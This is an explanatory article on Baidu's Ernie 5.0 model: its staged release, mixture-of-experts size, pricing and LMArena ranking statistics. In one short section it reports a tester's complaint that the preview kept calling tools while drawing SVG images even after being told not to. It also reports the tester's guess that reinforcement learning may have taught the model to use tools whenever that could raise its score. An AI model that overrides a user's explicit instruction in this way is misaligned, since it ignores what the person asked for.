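# Baidu's Ernie 5.0: its January 2026 release, its design and its LMArena ranking

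## Ernie 5.0, Baidu and the basic ideas

Ernie 5.0 is a large AI model from Baidu, the Chinese search company, that takes in and produces text, images, video and audio. Baidu showed a preview in November 2025 and officially released the model on 22 January 2026. A week earlier, the version ERNIE-5.0-0110 ranked eighth in the world and first among Chinese models for text on LMArena, a public website where users vote between two anonymous answers. According to The Decoder's *Ernie 5.0*, its score of 1,460 points put it about level with OpenAI's slightly older GPT-5.1 (High).

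The result drew attention partly because Baidu had been the first large Chinese technology company to launch a chatbot, but rivals had overtaken it over the next two years.

### Baidu and the earlier Ernie models

Baidu was founded in 2000 and is based in Beijing. It dominated search in the desktop era, then lost ground to Alibaba and Tencent as China moved to the mobile internet, according to Caixin's *AI Chips, Cloud and Robotaxis Offer Baidu a Second Act* (2025). Its main app still had 679 million monthly users in December 2025, but its old advertising business is shrinking. In its results for 2025, Baidu (2026) reported revenue of 129.1 billion yuan (about $18.5 billion), down 3% on the year, while the part it counts as AI-powered grew by 48% to 40 billion yuan. Baidu needs its AI to sell, so it has a commercial interest in the claims it makes about Ernie.

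The chatbot, Ernie Bot, appeared in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI's ChatGPT. By the end of that year, Baidu claimed it had more than 100 million users (Lim, 2025, *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*). Ernie 4.0 followed in October 2023, and Baidu claimed that it matched OpenAI's GPT-4, according to ThePrint.

Baidu kept these models closed, and its co-founder and chief executive, Robin Li, defended the policy in an internal speech in April 2024. *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says* (Liu, 2024) reported that Li thought most open models of the day were small and untested at scale. He also rejected the comparison with open software such as Linux. Outsiders can read a program's code and improve it, but a published model is a huge list of numbers, and nobody can tell from the list why the numbers are what they are. Meta did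 most of the development even on Llama, its open model. Li also said that "being closed source allows us to make money," which in turn attracts computing power and talent (TechNode, 2024).

The argument was reasonable enough in early 2024, when, by Li's account, the best models in both China and the United States were closed. It looked weaker after January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, released its R1 model openly. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, and it rivalled American systems that had cost far more to build. Baidu had no reasoning model of its own until that March, and it added R1 to its search engine. Fortune (2025) reported that Alibaba's open Qwen models, and then DeepSeek's, had won more recognition among developers than Ernie.

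By then Baidu had also lost its lead with the general public. Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, came out in August 2023 and passed Ernie Bot in downloads before the end of the year. By May 2024 it also had more monthly users on iPhones in China, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower cited in Fortune (2024).

Analysts disagreed about why Baidu had fallen behind. In CNBC's *Baidu, once China's generative AI leader, is battling to regain its position* (2025), Kai Wang of Morningstar blamed the company's closed approach, because Baidu had to build everything from scratch while developers of open models could reuse one another's work. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research said that Baidu was "clearly in catch-up mode", mainly because it had innovated slowly and misread the market. The closed approach was probably only part of Baidu's trouble. It may matter to developers,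 but people choosing a chatbot in an app store have little reason to care whether the model behind it is open. Doubao became more popular with them for other reasons, and the South China Morning Post pointed to ByteDance's regular upgrades.

Li changed course in February 2025, telling analysts that DeepSeek had taught Baidu that releasing its best models openly "can greatly help adoption" (Fortune, 2025). Ernie 4.5 came out in March, and on 30 June (Fan, 2025) Baidu published ten models of the 4.5 series for anyone to download. But it kept its next flagship, Ernie 5.0, closed. When Baidu previewed that model in November, Taipei Times (2025) still described the company as "trying to keep up".

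### How a model of this kind works

Language models read and predict units called *tokens*. In text, a token is often a piece of a word, so a model might split "unhelpful" into "un", "help" and "ful". In other modalities (types of data), a token can be a patch of an image or a slice of sound. Baidu calls Ernie 5.0 "omni-modal" because it takes in and produces all four modalities.

An *autoregressive* model produces its output step by step, each step conditioned on what came before. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Peru is". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.95 to "Lima" and a sliver to each of many thousands of others. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is then a product of these single steps:

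P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where each x is a token and the bar means "given". Baidu's ERNIE Team, in the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), described how it stretched this scheme to cover images, video and audio, with the model predicting groups of tokens instead of single ones.

The model computes those probabilities using its *parameters*, the numbers it has learned. For example, a simple model might predict a flat's rent from its floor area with the formula rent = a × area + b, where a and b are chosen to fit a few hundred known rents. That model has two parameters, a and b. A large language model has billions or trillions of parameters and a far more complicated formula, but its parameters are also numbers fitted to data.

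Most of the fitting happens in *pre-training*, when the model learns to predict large amounts of data. For text, the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. The penalty is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9. The training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. Ernie 5.0's pre-training data included trillions of tokens of text.

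Pretraining produces a *base model*, which is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. If asked "What is the capital of Peru?", it may well continue with a second quiz question, since quiz questions often come in lists. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant that answers "Lima". Ernie 5.0 went through two stages of post-training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the ERNIE Team trained the model on instructions paired with good responses. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checking system scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

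All of this works with an ordinary "dense" model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Ernie 5.0 is a *mixture of experts*, or MoE. Each MoE layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each token. The largest Ernie 4.5 model has 64 experts for text and uses 8 of them per token, according to the configuration that Baidu published. Some of the other 56 may well be used for the next token. The name "expert" is slightly misleading, because any division of labour among the networks emerges in training rather than from someone assigning them subjects such as chemistry or French.

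Developers usually test how good the finished model is with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with a set way of scoring the answers. If a benchmark has 200 mathematics problems and a model solves 150, it scores 75%, and anyone with access to the model can run the same test. On LMArena, users instead ask their own questions and vote for the answer they prefer.

A model has *open weights* when its developer publishes the parameters for download, so that others can run it themselves. News reports often call such models "open source", which is imprecise because the training data usually stays private. Ernie 4.5 has open weights, so a hospital could run it on its own machines and keep patient records in the building. The licence also allows commercial use. To use Ernie 5.0, the hospital would have to send its text to Baidu, either through the chatbot or through Qianfan, the cloud platform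 where businesses and developers pay to use Baidu's models.

### What 2.4 trillion parameters amount to

Baidu advertised Ernie 5.0 with one very big number and one small one: 2.4 trillion parameters, of which less than 3% are active, as Zheng (2026), in *Baidu releases latest version of its Ernie chatbot*, reported from the launch. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* likewise gives an activation rate below 3%, for what it calls a trillion-parameter model. The total counts every parameter in the model. The active count covers only those that the model uses to process one token. Hence:

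2,400 billion × 0.03 = 72 billion

The model therefore uses fewer than 72 billion parameters for any given token. The exact number is unclear, because "below 3%" could also mean 2%, which would be 48 billion.

The amount of computation depends on the number of active parameters rather than the total. As a rule of thumb, each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so Ernie 5.0 needs fewer than about 144 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same total size would need 4.8 trillion, more than 33 times as many.

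The memory needed depends on the total number of parameters, because the router may send the next token to any expert, and fast answers require all the experts to be loaded. At one byte per parameter, 2.4 trillion parameters take up 2.4 terabytes. The accelerators that run such models, specialised chips of the kind Nvidia sells, often hold 80 gigabytes each, so storing the weights takes 2,400 ÷ 80 = 30 of them. Conversations in progress need additional memory. At two bytes per parameter, which is also common, the weights take 60 accelerators. At half a byte, which Baidu says it can achieve with Ernie 4.5, they would take 15.

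The largest open Ernie 4.5 model makes a useful comparison:

| | Largest Ernie 4.5 | Ernie 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 424 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 47 billion | under 72 billion |
| Active share | about 11% | under 3% |
| Memory for the weights, at one byte each | 424 gigabytes | 2,400 gigabytes |
| 80-gigabyte accelerators for the weights alone | 6 | 30 |

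From Ernie 4.5 to Ernie 5.0, the total number of parameters grew more than fivefold, while the number active per token rose by roughly half at most. This added a lot of capacity for a modest increase in computation per token, but it requires more memory. Running the model probably also takes more hardware than the table suggests. Baidu's instructions for Ernie 4.5 call for 16 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each, although the model's weights would fit on 11 even at two bytes per weight.

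It is unclear whether Ernie 5.0 is bigger than its American rivals. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not disclosed the sizes of their recent closed models, and outside estimates ranged from 200 billion to 1.8 trillion parameters, according to The Stack's *Baidu's 2.4 trillion param GPT rival goes GA, investors love it*. A parameter count is a decent guide to what a model costs to host but a poor guide to the quality of its answers, which has to be judged from the model's performance.

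### Who produced the evidence

Much of what is known about Ernie 5.0 comes from Baidu. The company's announcements began with a press release presenting the preview (Baidu, 2025). The ERNIE Team's technical report of 4 February 2026, about three weeks after the LMArena ranking, describes the model's design and the team's experiments on it, and lists many benchmark results that the team compiled itself.

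LMArena's users cast the votes, and the site's operators turned them into scores. A smaller number of benchmark results come from testers outside Baidu. The sources on the competition and on events after January 2026 are a mix of market-research data, journalism and announcements from rival companies, which have their own models to sell. Baidu is the only source on what is inside Ernie 5.0, because outsiders can prompt the model and judge its answers, but without the weights they cannot count its parameters or observe how its router works.

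## What Baidu announced and released

Baidu released Ernie 5.0 in stages, from a preview on 13 November 2025 to a technical report on 4 February 2026. It revised the model during that time, so a claim about "Ernie 5.0" from November may refer to an earlier version than the one people were using in January.

### From preview to release

On 12 November, the day before Baidu announced the model, its cloud platform Qianfan already listed it as a flagship under the name ERNIE-5.0-Thinking-Preview, according to Toolnavs' *Wenxin 5.0 unveiled on the Qianfan platform*. ("Wenxin" is Ernie's Chinese name, and "Thinking" marks a reasoning model.) The next day, Robin Li spoke at Baidu World, the company's annual showcase, and Baidu announced that the public could try the preview in Ernie Bot and businesses could use it through Qianfan. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 only hours earlier, according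 to VentureBeat, so Baidu's slides compared its new model with one that OpenAI had just replaced.

Baidu had two previews. One was meant to balance the four modalities. Baidu tuned the other, ERNIE 5.0 Preview 1022, for text and tested it on LMArena. So the model that won votes for its prose in November may not have been the one Baidu was promoting for its handling of images and sound. It is unclear whether Baidu kept the two versions separate in January.

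Another version, Preview-1203, followed in December. Pandaily's *Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 Preview Tops LMSYS Arena, Surpassing GPT-5.2* (2025) put it first in the world on LMArena's text ranking, with 1,451 points. This is hard to believe, because a newer version with more points ranked eighth three weeks later. The numbers in the version names appear to be dates, namely 22 October, 3 December and, for ERNIE-5.0-0110 in the January ranking, 10 January.

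When LMArena listed that last version on 15 January, its name no longer included "Preview". Wu Tian, a Baidu vice-president, presented the model at a launch event in Shanghai a week later. News reports treated the event as the launch of a new model, but in its results of 26 February Baidu listed the January release as "an updated version of ERNIE 5.0". Li used nearly the same words with analysts that day, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call. He also told them that Baidu had split its model developers into two teams. One works on the main model, and the other adapts models to particular Baidu products and makes them smaller, faster and cheaper.

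The modest description seems right. A company usually labels a model a preview to warn customers that it may change or withdraw the model at short notice, so businesses can take the label's removal as a sign that they can start to build on the model. The version was new, and developers could call "ernie-5.0" as well as the older preview name, according to the model catalogue LLM Reference. The public still used Ernie's website and app, businesses still used Qianfan, and the weights stayed private. Neither Zheng's report from the launch nor The Decoder's article mentions any new guarantee to customers, such as a promise to keep a version running for a set time.

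### Access

Individuals could use the preview for free in Ernie Bot. Fortune (2025) had reported in February that Baidu was making the chatbot free, which the company attributed to lower running costs. VentureBeat's reporter had to select Ernie 5.0 from a menu of models, so someone who typed a question into Ernie Bot in November without choosing a model may well have got an answer from an older one.

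Reports from January differ on whether developers could use the official version through an *application programming interface*, or API, which lets their own software send text to the model and receive its answers. The Decoder wrote that the model was available only on Ernie's website "for now". Zheng reported on 22 January that businesses and developers could use it through Qianfan, and AIgazine also wrote that the official release was live on both the website and Qianfan.

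Zheng's account is more likely. Qianfan had offered the preview since November, and Baidu would have had little reason to hold a launch event for a version that its paying customers could not buy. The Decoder may have been right when it published its article, which cites the 15 January ranking but does not mention the Shanghai event, and so could describe the days between the two. Or its reporter may have looked only at the public website.

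Access was probably harder in practice for people outside China. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests on most leading models, has no score for the preview in *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* and gives the reason as "No publicly available API". The preview is also missing from the firm's standard comparison of intelligence, speed and cost. The current version of the entry dates from August 2026, and Baidu could have retired the preview by then.

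### Limits and prices

The model accepts up to 128,000 tokens at a time and can write up to 64,000, according to *Baidu's Multimodal Bids*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI about the preview. The input limit, called the context length, covers everything the model can take into account at once, including the earlier part of a conversation. Three English words usually take roughly four tokens, so 128,000 tokens is about 96,000 words, the length of a fairly long novel. Toolnavs found "64K or 128K" in Qianfan's description, so some versions may have had the smaller limit. The larger limit is consistent with the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*, in which the ERNIE Team describes training the model on sequences of 8,000 tokens, then 32,000, then 128,000.

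Qianfan charged 0.006 yuan per thousand tokens of input and 0.024 yuan per thousand of output in November, as VentureBeat reported. That is 6 yuan and 24 yuan per million tokens, or about $0.85 and $3.40. Suppose a law firm sends in a contract of 20,000 tokens and gets back a summary of 2,000:

20 × 0.006 + 2 × 0.024 = 0.168 yuan, or about 2.4 US cents

The same job would have cost about 4.5 cents with GPT-5.1, for which OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. With Baidu's Ernie 4.5 Turbo it would have cost a third of a cent. Ernie 5.0 was therefore cheaper than its American rivals but cost seven and a half times as much as the model that many Baidu customers were already using. Alibaba charged the same for one of its Qwen3 models as Baidu did for Ernie 5.0, so this looks like the going rate for a leading Chinese model.

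The launch does not seem to have changed the price. Catalogues that give 22 January as the release date list prices of $0.84 to $0.89 for input and $3.37 to $3.54 for output. Exchange-rate changes could explain the spread.

A higher price appeared later. AnotherWrapper's *ERNIE 5.0 Pricing* (2026) gives $1.40 for input and $5.60 for output on 30 August 2026, citing Baidu's international price page. This looks like an increase of almost two-thirds, but there is a likelier explanation. A reseller's page, *Baidu ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview API*, lists two rates, one for requests with up to 32,000 tokens of input and a higher one for longer requests:

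| Price per million tokens | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Qianfan, November 2025 (VentureBeat) | 6 yuan ($0.85) | 24 yuan ($3.40) |
| Reseller, up to 32,000 tokens of input | 6.25 yuan ($0.89) | 25 yuan ($3.57) |
| Reseller, over 32,000 tokens of input | 10.50 yuan ($1.50) | 40 yuan ($5.72) |
| International price, August 2026 (AnotherWrapper) | $1.40 | $5.60 |

The dollar figures for the reseller, AnotherWrapper, use the year-end exchange rate in Baidu's results, 6.9931 yuan to the dollar. AnotherWrapper's lower rate is about 4% above Qianfan's November price, presumably its margin, and its higher rate is close to the August price. The higher rate may therefore be based on Baidu's rate for long requests. If so, the November headline price applied only to short requests, and a customer who used most of the 128,000-token context would have paid far more per token from the start.

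### What users could get out of it

Baidu's term "omni-modal" covers output as well as input. There is little evidence, however, that ordinary users could get anything other than text from the model in January.

The API version probably gave developers only text as output. The catalogue ModelCompare lists text, images and video as its inputs and text as its only output. *Baidu's Multimodal Bids* lists all four modalities as output, but that article summarises what Baidu had announced, whereas a catalogue for developers has to describe what the model returns when a program calls it. ModelCompare may still have left something out, and it also omits audio as an input.

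There is no good record of which pictures, clips or sounds on the website or app came from Ernie 5.0 itself. Even users who received a picture could not have been sure, because a chatbot can pass a request to a separate image generator and display the result as its own. Baidu showed scores for image generation in November, so a version that made images presumably existed inside the company, but that doesn't mean customers could use it.

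Baidu's promotion of the model also focused on text output. Its November press release listed the model's strengths as multimodal understanding, instruction following, creative writing, factual reasoning, planning and tool use. In January, according to Zheng, the company claimed breakthroughs in multimodal understanding, coding and creative writing. All of these abilities result in text or in actions taken through text, and "understanding" refers to the model's inputs. The main demonstration was also in text. The model imitated *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel about the decline of a great family, and wrote a plan for restructuring the assets of the family's Grand View Garden.

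If Baidu's technical report is accurate, "omni-modal" fairly described how the company had trained Ernie 5.0. But in January it was doubtful that the term also described the product, because a business that wanted an API to generate video had no good reason to think Ernie 5.0 would do it.

### An early fault

The best-documented complaint about the preview concerned *tool calls*, in which a model uses other software to do something, such as search the web or run code, and then works with the result. A developer and tester who posts on X as Lisan al Gaib asked the preview to draw pictures in SVG, a format that describes images in code. A model can write this code without tools, but Ernie 5.0 called them repeatedly, even after the tester told it not to.

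Baidu's benchmark results had impressed the tester, who suspected either that reinforcement learning had damaged the model or that something was wrong with the chat website or its hidden instructions. Baidu's support account replied within hours that this was a known bug, that "certain syntax can consistently trigger it", and that a fix was on the way. It suggested rewording the prompt in the meantime.

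Baidu confirmed one person's complaint, but its reply did not establish the cause. If the fault was in the website, Baidu could fix it quickly. A fault caused by reinforcement learning would be more serious, because a model that has learned to use tools whenever they might raise its score may need more training to stop. It is also unclear whether the January version still had the problem.

The episode shows that a model can do well on benchmarks and still be irritating to use. Baidu had named instruction following and tool use among the model's particular strengths, but the preview failed at both on a simple request.

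### Where the headline claims came from

Baidu's English press release of 13 November does not give Ernie 5.0's size. The model's best-known number, 2.4 trillion parameters, appears in *Baidu’s Multimodal Bids*, which seems to date from late November or early December, since it mentions Google's Gemini 3 but treats GPT-5.1 as OpenAI's latest model. Pandaily repeated the number on 24 December. At the Shanghai launch, Zheng attributed it to the company, and the English-language coverage gives no more direct source.

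In the technical report, the ERNIE Team describes the model only as "trillion-parameter", even in the abstract and the sections on architecture and pre-training, where an exact size would normally appear. Engineers often use that phrase for any model with one trillion parameters or more, so it is consistent with 2.4 trillion but does not confirm it.

*Baidu's Multimodal Bids* also gives the active parameters as "less than 72 billion", but that is simply 3% of the same 2.4 trillion total, so it doesn't independently confirm the total. Neither do the many articles that repeat the total, because they all rely on Baidu. Still, there is no particular reason to doubt it. Baidu would gain little from inventing an exact number that its own engineers know to be false, and a company that wanted to look efficient might prefer a smaller one.

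The claim that Ernie 5.0 equalled the best American models is less certain. At Baidu World, the company showed slides in which the preview matched or beat GPT-5 (set to high reasoning effort) and Gemini 2.5 Pro at reasoning about images, understanding documents and answering questions about pictures. Baidu said the preview beat both on OCRBench, DocVQA and ChartQA, which test how well a model reads documents and charts, and described its audio results as competitive. VentureBeat noted that Baidu had not published full details or raw scores, and that nobody outside the company had yet verified the results.

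eWeek's *Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 Takes Aim at OpenAI, Google* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Ernie did not always rank first in the comparisons on Baidu's slides. The comparisons covered language, audio and visual tasks and also included DeepSeek.

In a stronger version of the claim, the model matched or beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on more than 40 benchmarks. That number does not appear in Baidu's English press release or in VentureBeat's and eWeek's accounts of the slides. It could mean that Ernie at least tied them on every test, or that it was about even with them on average, in which case it could have lost on half the tests. Without the list of tests, every model's score on each, and the settings, such as how long each model could reason and how many attempts it got, readers can't tell which is meant and can learn very little from the number about how good the model is.

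Coverage of the January launch was also inconsistent. Parameter, an investors' site, reported that Baidu claimed the model was better than models from Google and OpenAI, while AIgazine, describing results on text benchmarks, called it competitive with other advanced systems. Baidu published detailed scores only in the technical report, thirteen days after the launch.

The ERNIE Team also claims in that report that, to its knowledge, Ernie 5.0 is the first production-scale model with a trillion parameters that both understands and generates several modalities in one autoregressive system. The team limits this claim to "publicly disclosed models". Google and OpenAI keep the designs of their leading models secret, so either of them could have built something similar earlier without the ERNIE Team knowing. The claim may well be true as worded, but it doesn't show that Baidu built such a model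 first.

Zheng also reported that 835 human experts had helped to develop the model. They came from fields such as finance, healthcare, physics and literature, and advised on knowledge, writing quality and values. Baidu did not explain how much work each of them did.

### What stayed undisclosed

For most of January, outsiders had almost no technical information about Ernie 5.0. The Decoder found no weights, technical report or detailed documentation, and *Baidu’s Multimodal Bids* had earlier listed the training data and methods as undisclosed.

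The technical report filled the second of those gaps fairly well. It describes the stages of training, how fast the model learned in each, and the methods used to keep reinforcement learning stable. It lists the kinds of text the ERNIE Team used, such as web pages, books, scientific publications and code, but does not give an exact total or name the collections. It also omits the number of layers, the number of experts in each layer and how many of them the router picks for a token. Baidu had published those three numbers for Ernie 4.5, because anyone who downloads a model needs them to run it.

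Baidu still published the weights of a much smaller model, ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-Thinking, which it released two days before the November preview. The model takes in images and video and answers in text. It has 28 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, and runs on a single 80-gigabyte accelerator, so a mid-sized company could run it for itself. The weights are free and licensed for commercial use. Baidu charged for the larger Ernie 5.0, which AnotherWrapper still listed as proprietary on 30 August 2026, seven months after the Shanghai launch.

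## The LMArena votes and the ranking of 15 January 2026

Voting on LMArena was the best evidence of Ernie 5.0's quality in January 2026, before Baidu published detailed test scores. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and its operators shortened its name from LMArena to Arena on 28 January 2026, two weeks after they listed ERNIE-5.0-0110.

### How votes become scores

On LMArena, a user types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The user votes for one answer or declares a tie, and only then learns which models wrote them. Someone who dislikes a company therefore can't easily vote against its model.

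The operators discard votes on answers that reveal which model wrote them, for instance when a model introduces itself as Ernie. They also remove votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began to apply its filters more consistently on 13 January, the day before it added ERNIE-5.0-0110 to the text ranking. The rankings changed little as a result.

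A simple percentage of wins would be a poor score, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look better than one that kept meeting the leaders. LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that allows for the strength of each opponent. It gives every AI model a single number. If model A has score a and model B has score b, the chance that a user prefers A's answer is:

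P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

With equal scores the exponent is zero, so the chance is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If A leads by 10 points, 10^(−10/400) is about 0.944, and 1/1.944 is about 51.4%. A 40-point lead gives 55.7%, a 100-point lead 64% and a 400-point lead 91%. These percentages are shares of the vote, with ties split evenly. Adding 500 to every model's score would leave the predictions unchanged, so a score of 1,460 is meaningful only in comparison with another model's score.

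To find the scores, a program adjusts the numbers for all the models together until they make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Fitting the scores together lets LMArena compare models that have rarely been paired. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C. Each result is worth about 70 points, so A should be about 140 points above C, and the formula predicts that A will win 69% of their votes. The prediction could be wrong if C is good at the things A is bad at, since a single number per model cannot represent that.

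LMArena also adjusts the scores for style. People tend to prefer longer answers, and answers with headings, bold type and bulleted lists, even when the content is no better. LMArena adds terms to the formula for differences in length and formatting between the two answers, and uses the votes to estimate how much each difference affects the result. Suppose again that A beats B 60% of the time, a lead of 70 points, but that A writes much longer answers. If a model whose answers were that much longer would win 54% of votes against an otherwise equal model, length accounts for 28 of the 70 points. A's adjusted lead is 42 points, which corresponds to 56% of the vote.

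Arena publishes its text rankings with and without this adjustment, and the default ranking includes it. A model that writes long answers may therefore win more votes than its default score suggests. In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct for two other biases in a new type of vote, one of which was a preference for the answer on the left.

### How certain a score is

A score based on a few thousand votes is only an estimate. LMArena measures the uncertainty with bootstrap resampling, according to *AI Text Arena*, CodeSOTA's copy of the ranking. A program draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, so some votes appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates the scores. It repeats this many times. The range containing the middle 95% of a model's scores is its confidence interval.

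The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of votes. ERNIE-5.0-0110 had 4,829 on 16 January. If two models are evenly matched, chance alone can shift the result of that many votes by about 1.4 percentage points in either direction (1.96 × 0.5/√4,829). Near 50%, each point of score is worth 0.144 percentage points of the vote, so the score could be off by roughly:

1.41 / 0.144 ≈ 9.8 points

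LMArena gave Ernie's score an interval of ±9. Halving an interval takes about four times as many votes, so models that have been on the site for a long time have the most precise scores.

### The top of the ranking

The Decoder took Ernie's score of 1,460 from the ranking of 15 January. A day later Ernie had 1,459 points and was still eighth of 298 models, according to LMArena's *Text Arena* (2026). If "0110" means 10 January, users cast all of Ernie's votes within about six days, and probably cast many of them before the site listed the model by name.

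LMArena's table from 16 January gives the company behind each model but not the model's name. The names for that date appear in MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026), a summary of the site's data by the Japanese bank. The last column below applies the Bradley-Terry formula to Ernie's score and each rival's:

| Place | Model | Score | Votes | Ernie's expected share against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
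| 1 | Google Gemini 3 Pro | 1,490 ±5 | 27,827 | 45.6% |
| 2 | xAI Grok 4.1 (Thinking) | 1,477 ±5 | 27,985 | 47.4% |
| 3 | Google Gemini 3 Flash | 1,472 ±6 | 13,245 | 48.1% |
| 4 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 (Thinking) | 1,470 ±5 | 19,898 | 48.4% |
| 5 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,467 ±5 | 21,241 | 48.8% |
| 6 | xAI Grok 4.1 | 1,465 ±5 | 32,015 | 49.1% |
| 7 | Google Gemini 3 Flash (Thinking) | 1,462 ±7 | 9,644 | 49.6% |
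| 8 | Baidu ERNIE-5.0-0110 | 1,459 ±9 | 4,829 | – |
| 9 | OpenAI GPT-5.1 (High) | 1,458 ±5 | 24,439 | 50.1% |
| 10 | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,451 ±3 | 87,641 | 51.2% |
| 11 | Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,451 ±4 | 38,441 | 51.2% |

The names in the last two rows are slightly uncertain. MUFG lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 tenth, while LMArena lists a Google model tenth and an Anthropic model eleventh, with equal scores. The Google model is almost certainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been on the site long enough to collect that many votes.

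Ernie's score was close to those of most models ranked near it. Ernie would be expected to win about 456 of 1,000 votes against Gemini 3 Pro and about 501 of 1,000 against GPT-5.1 (High), so The Decoder was right to call Ernie and GPT-5.1 (High) level. Someone who used Ernie and Gemini 3 Pro side by side for an afternoon probably couldn't tell which ranked higher from how often each gave the better answer.

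LMArena also gives each model a range of possible places, and Ernie's ran from 3rd to 15th. The best place counts only the models whose score intervals lie wholly above Ernie's, which ran from 1,450 to 1,468. Gemini 3 Pro's interval began at 1,485 and Grok 4.1 (Thinking)'s at 1,472, so both were clearly ahead. Gemini 3 Flash's interval began at 1,466 and overlapped with Ernie's, so Ernie could have been third. The worst place also counts every model whose interval overlaps with Ernie's as ahead of it.

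This is a cautious way to separate models, because two scores are unlikely to be wrong by their full margins of error in opposite directions. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the gap between Ernie and Gemini 3 Flash is √(9² + 6²), or about 11 points. The gap was 13, so Gemini 3 Flash was probably ahead as well. By the same calculation, Ernie's 8-point lead over both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is within the margin of error of nearly 10 points for each. The Decoder wrote that Ernie was ahead of both. Ernie's score was higher, but the lead is too small to rule out a tie.

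Ernie's position as the top Chinese model is more secure. The next best model from another Chinese company was GLM-4.7 from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), which ranked 19th with 1,441 points. Its interval ended at 1,448, just below the start of Ernie's. Even so, the 18-point gap means users would prefer Ernie's answer only about 53% of the time. Alibaba's best model was 25 points behind Ernie and DeepSeek's best was 36 behind, which corresponds to Ernie winning 54% and 55% of the votes against them.

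GLM-4.7 was also the highest-ranked open-weight model, since all 18 models above it were proprietary. A company that chose it over Ernie to run a Chinese model on its own machines gave up very little, at least by this measure.

AI CERTs' *ERNIE-5.0 cracks global top-10 leaderboard* gives 4,813 votes and an interval of ±9 for the score of 1,460. These numbers are close to those in LMArena's table, which had 16 more votes and a score one point lower. But the article puts GPT-5.2 (High) at the top with 1,534 points and "Gemini Ultra" on 1,497, although no model in LMArena's overall ranking scored above 1,490. It carries a disclaimer that some of its content may be AI-generated, so its other numbers are only worth using where another source supports them.

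### Second place in mathematics

LMArena also ranks models by type of prompt, using only the votes on prompts of that type. In mathematics, Ernie came second to GPT-5.2 (High), The Decoder reported. AI CERTs gives its score as 1,487 ±32, based on 315 votes. The interval is about right for so few votes, but LMArena's overall table can't confirm the score. If the score is correct, Ernie's true score in mathematics could have been anywhere from 1,455 to 1,519. Its second place was very provisional, because that range is as wide as the gap between 1st and 27th place in the overall ranking.

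GPT-5.2 (High) was already public, although some coverage described it as unreleased. LMArena had added it to the text ranking on 16 December. In January, OpenAI's best model in the overall ranking was the older GPT-5.1 (High), and its next best was 16th with 1,445 points, so GPT-5.2 (High) can have been no higher than 16th. Most people on LMArena were evidently not voting on mathematics, and being good at it did not raise a model's overall rank very much.

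### The earlier versions

Baidu had at least three other versions of Ernie 5.0 in the text ranking before January. The first, preview-1022, appeared on 7 November 2025, six days before Baidu announced the model. AIgazine's *ERNIE 5.0 Preview Climbs to No. 2 on LMArena Leaderboard* reported a score of 1,432 ±13 from 2,132 votes and a tie for second place. LMArena marked the score as preliminary, a label it uses when it tested a model anonymously before release and has not yet collected enough new votes.

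Gemini 2.5 Pro was first with 1,452 points, so it would have won about 53% of votes against the preview. That is a respectable result for Baidu, but the tie for second place made it look better than it was. LMArena seems to have given each model the best place its interval allowed. The interval for preview-1022 reached 1,445, so a rival counted as ahead only if its interval began above that. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) had warned that overlapping intervals would produce more ties, especially where models had few votes. With 20,000 votes and the same score, the preview would have had a narrower interval and quite possibly a lower place.

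Later reports put the same version 24th. Part of the drop came from LMArena adding Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 between 17 and 26 November. The rest probably came from ranking the models by score alone. On 16 January, a score of 1,432 would have been enough for 25th place.

The second version, preview-1103, joined on 9 December and attracted little attention. The lowest of Baidu's three entries on 16 January ranked 39th, with 1,417 points from 4,643 votes. The table doesn't name the models, so this entry could be either preview-1103 or preview-1022.

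LMArena added preview-1203 on 22 December. Pandaily wrongly reported that its 1,451 points put it first in the world. On 5 December, the top three models in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) already had 1,491, 1,481 and 1,471 points, and the seventh had 1,451. Gemini 3 Pro still had 1,490 in mid-January. The Baidu entry then in 12th place, with 1,450 ±7 points from 9,709 votes, was almost certainly preview-1203. It trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 40 points, which means that users would have preferred Gemini's answer 55.7% of the time.

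Pandaily also wrote that the preview outperformed GPT-5.2 in creative writing and complex tasks. The preview at least ranked above GPT-5.2 overall in January, though possibly by as few as 5 points.

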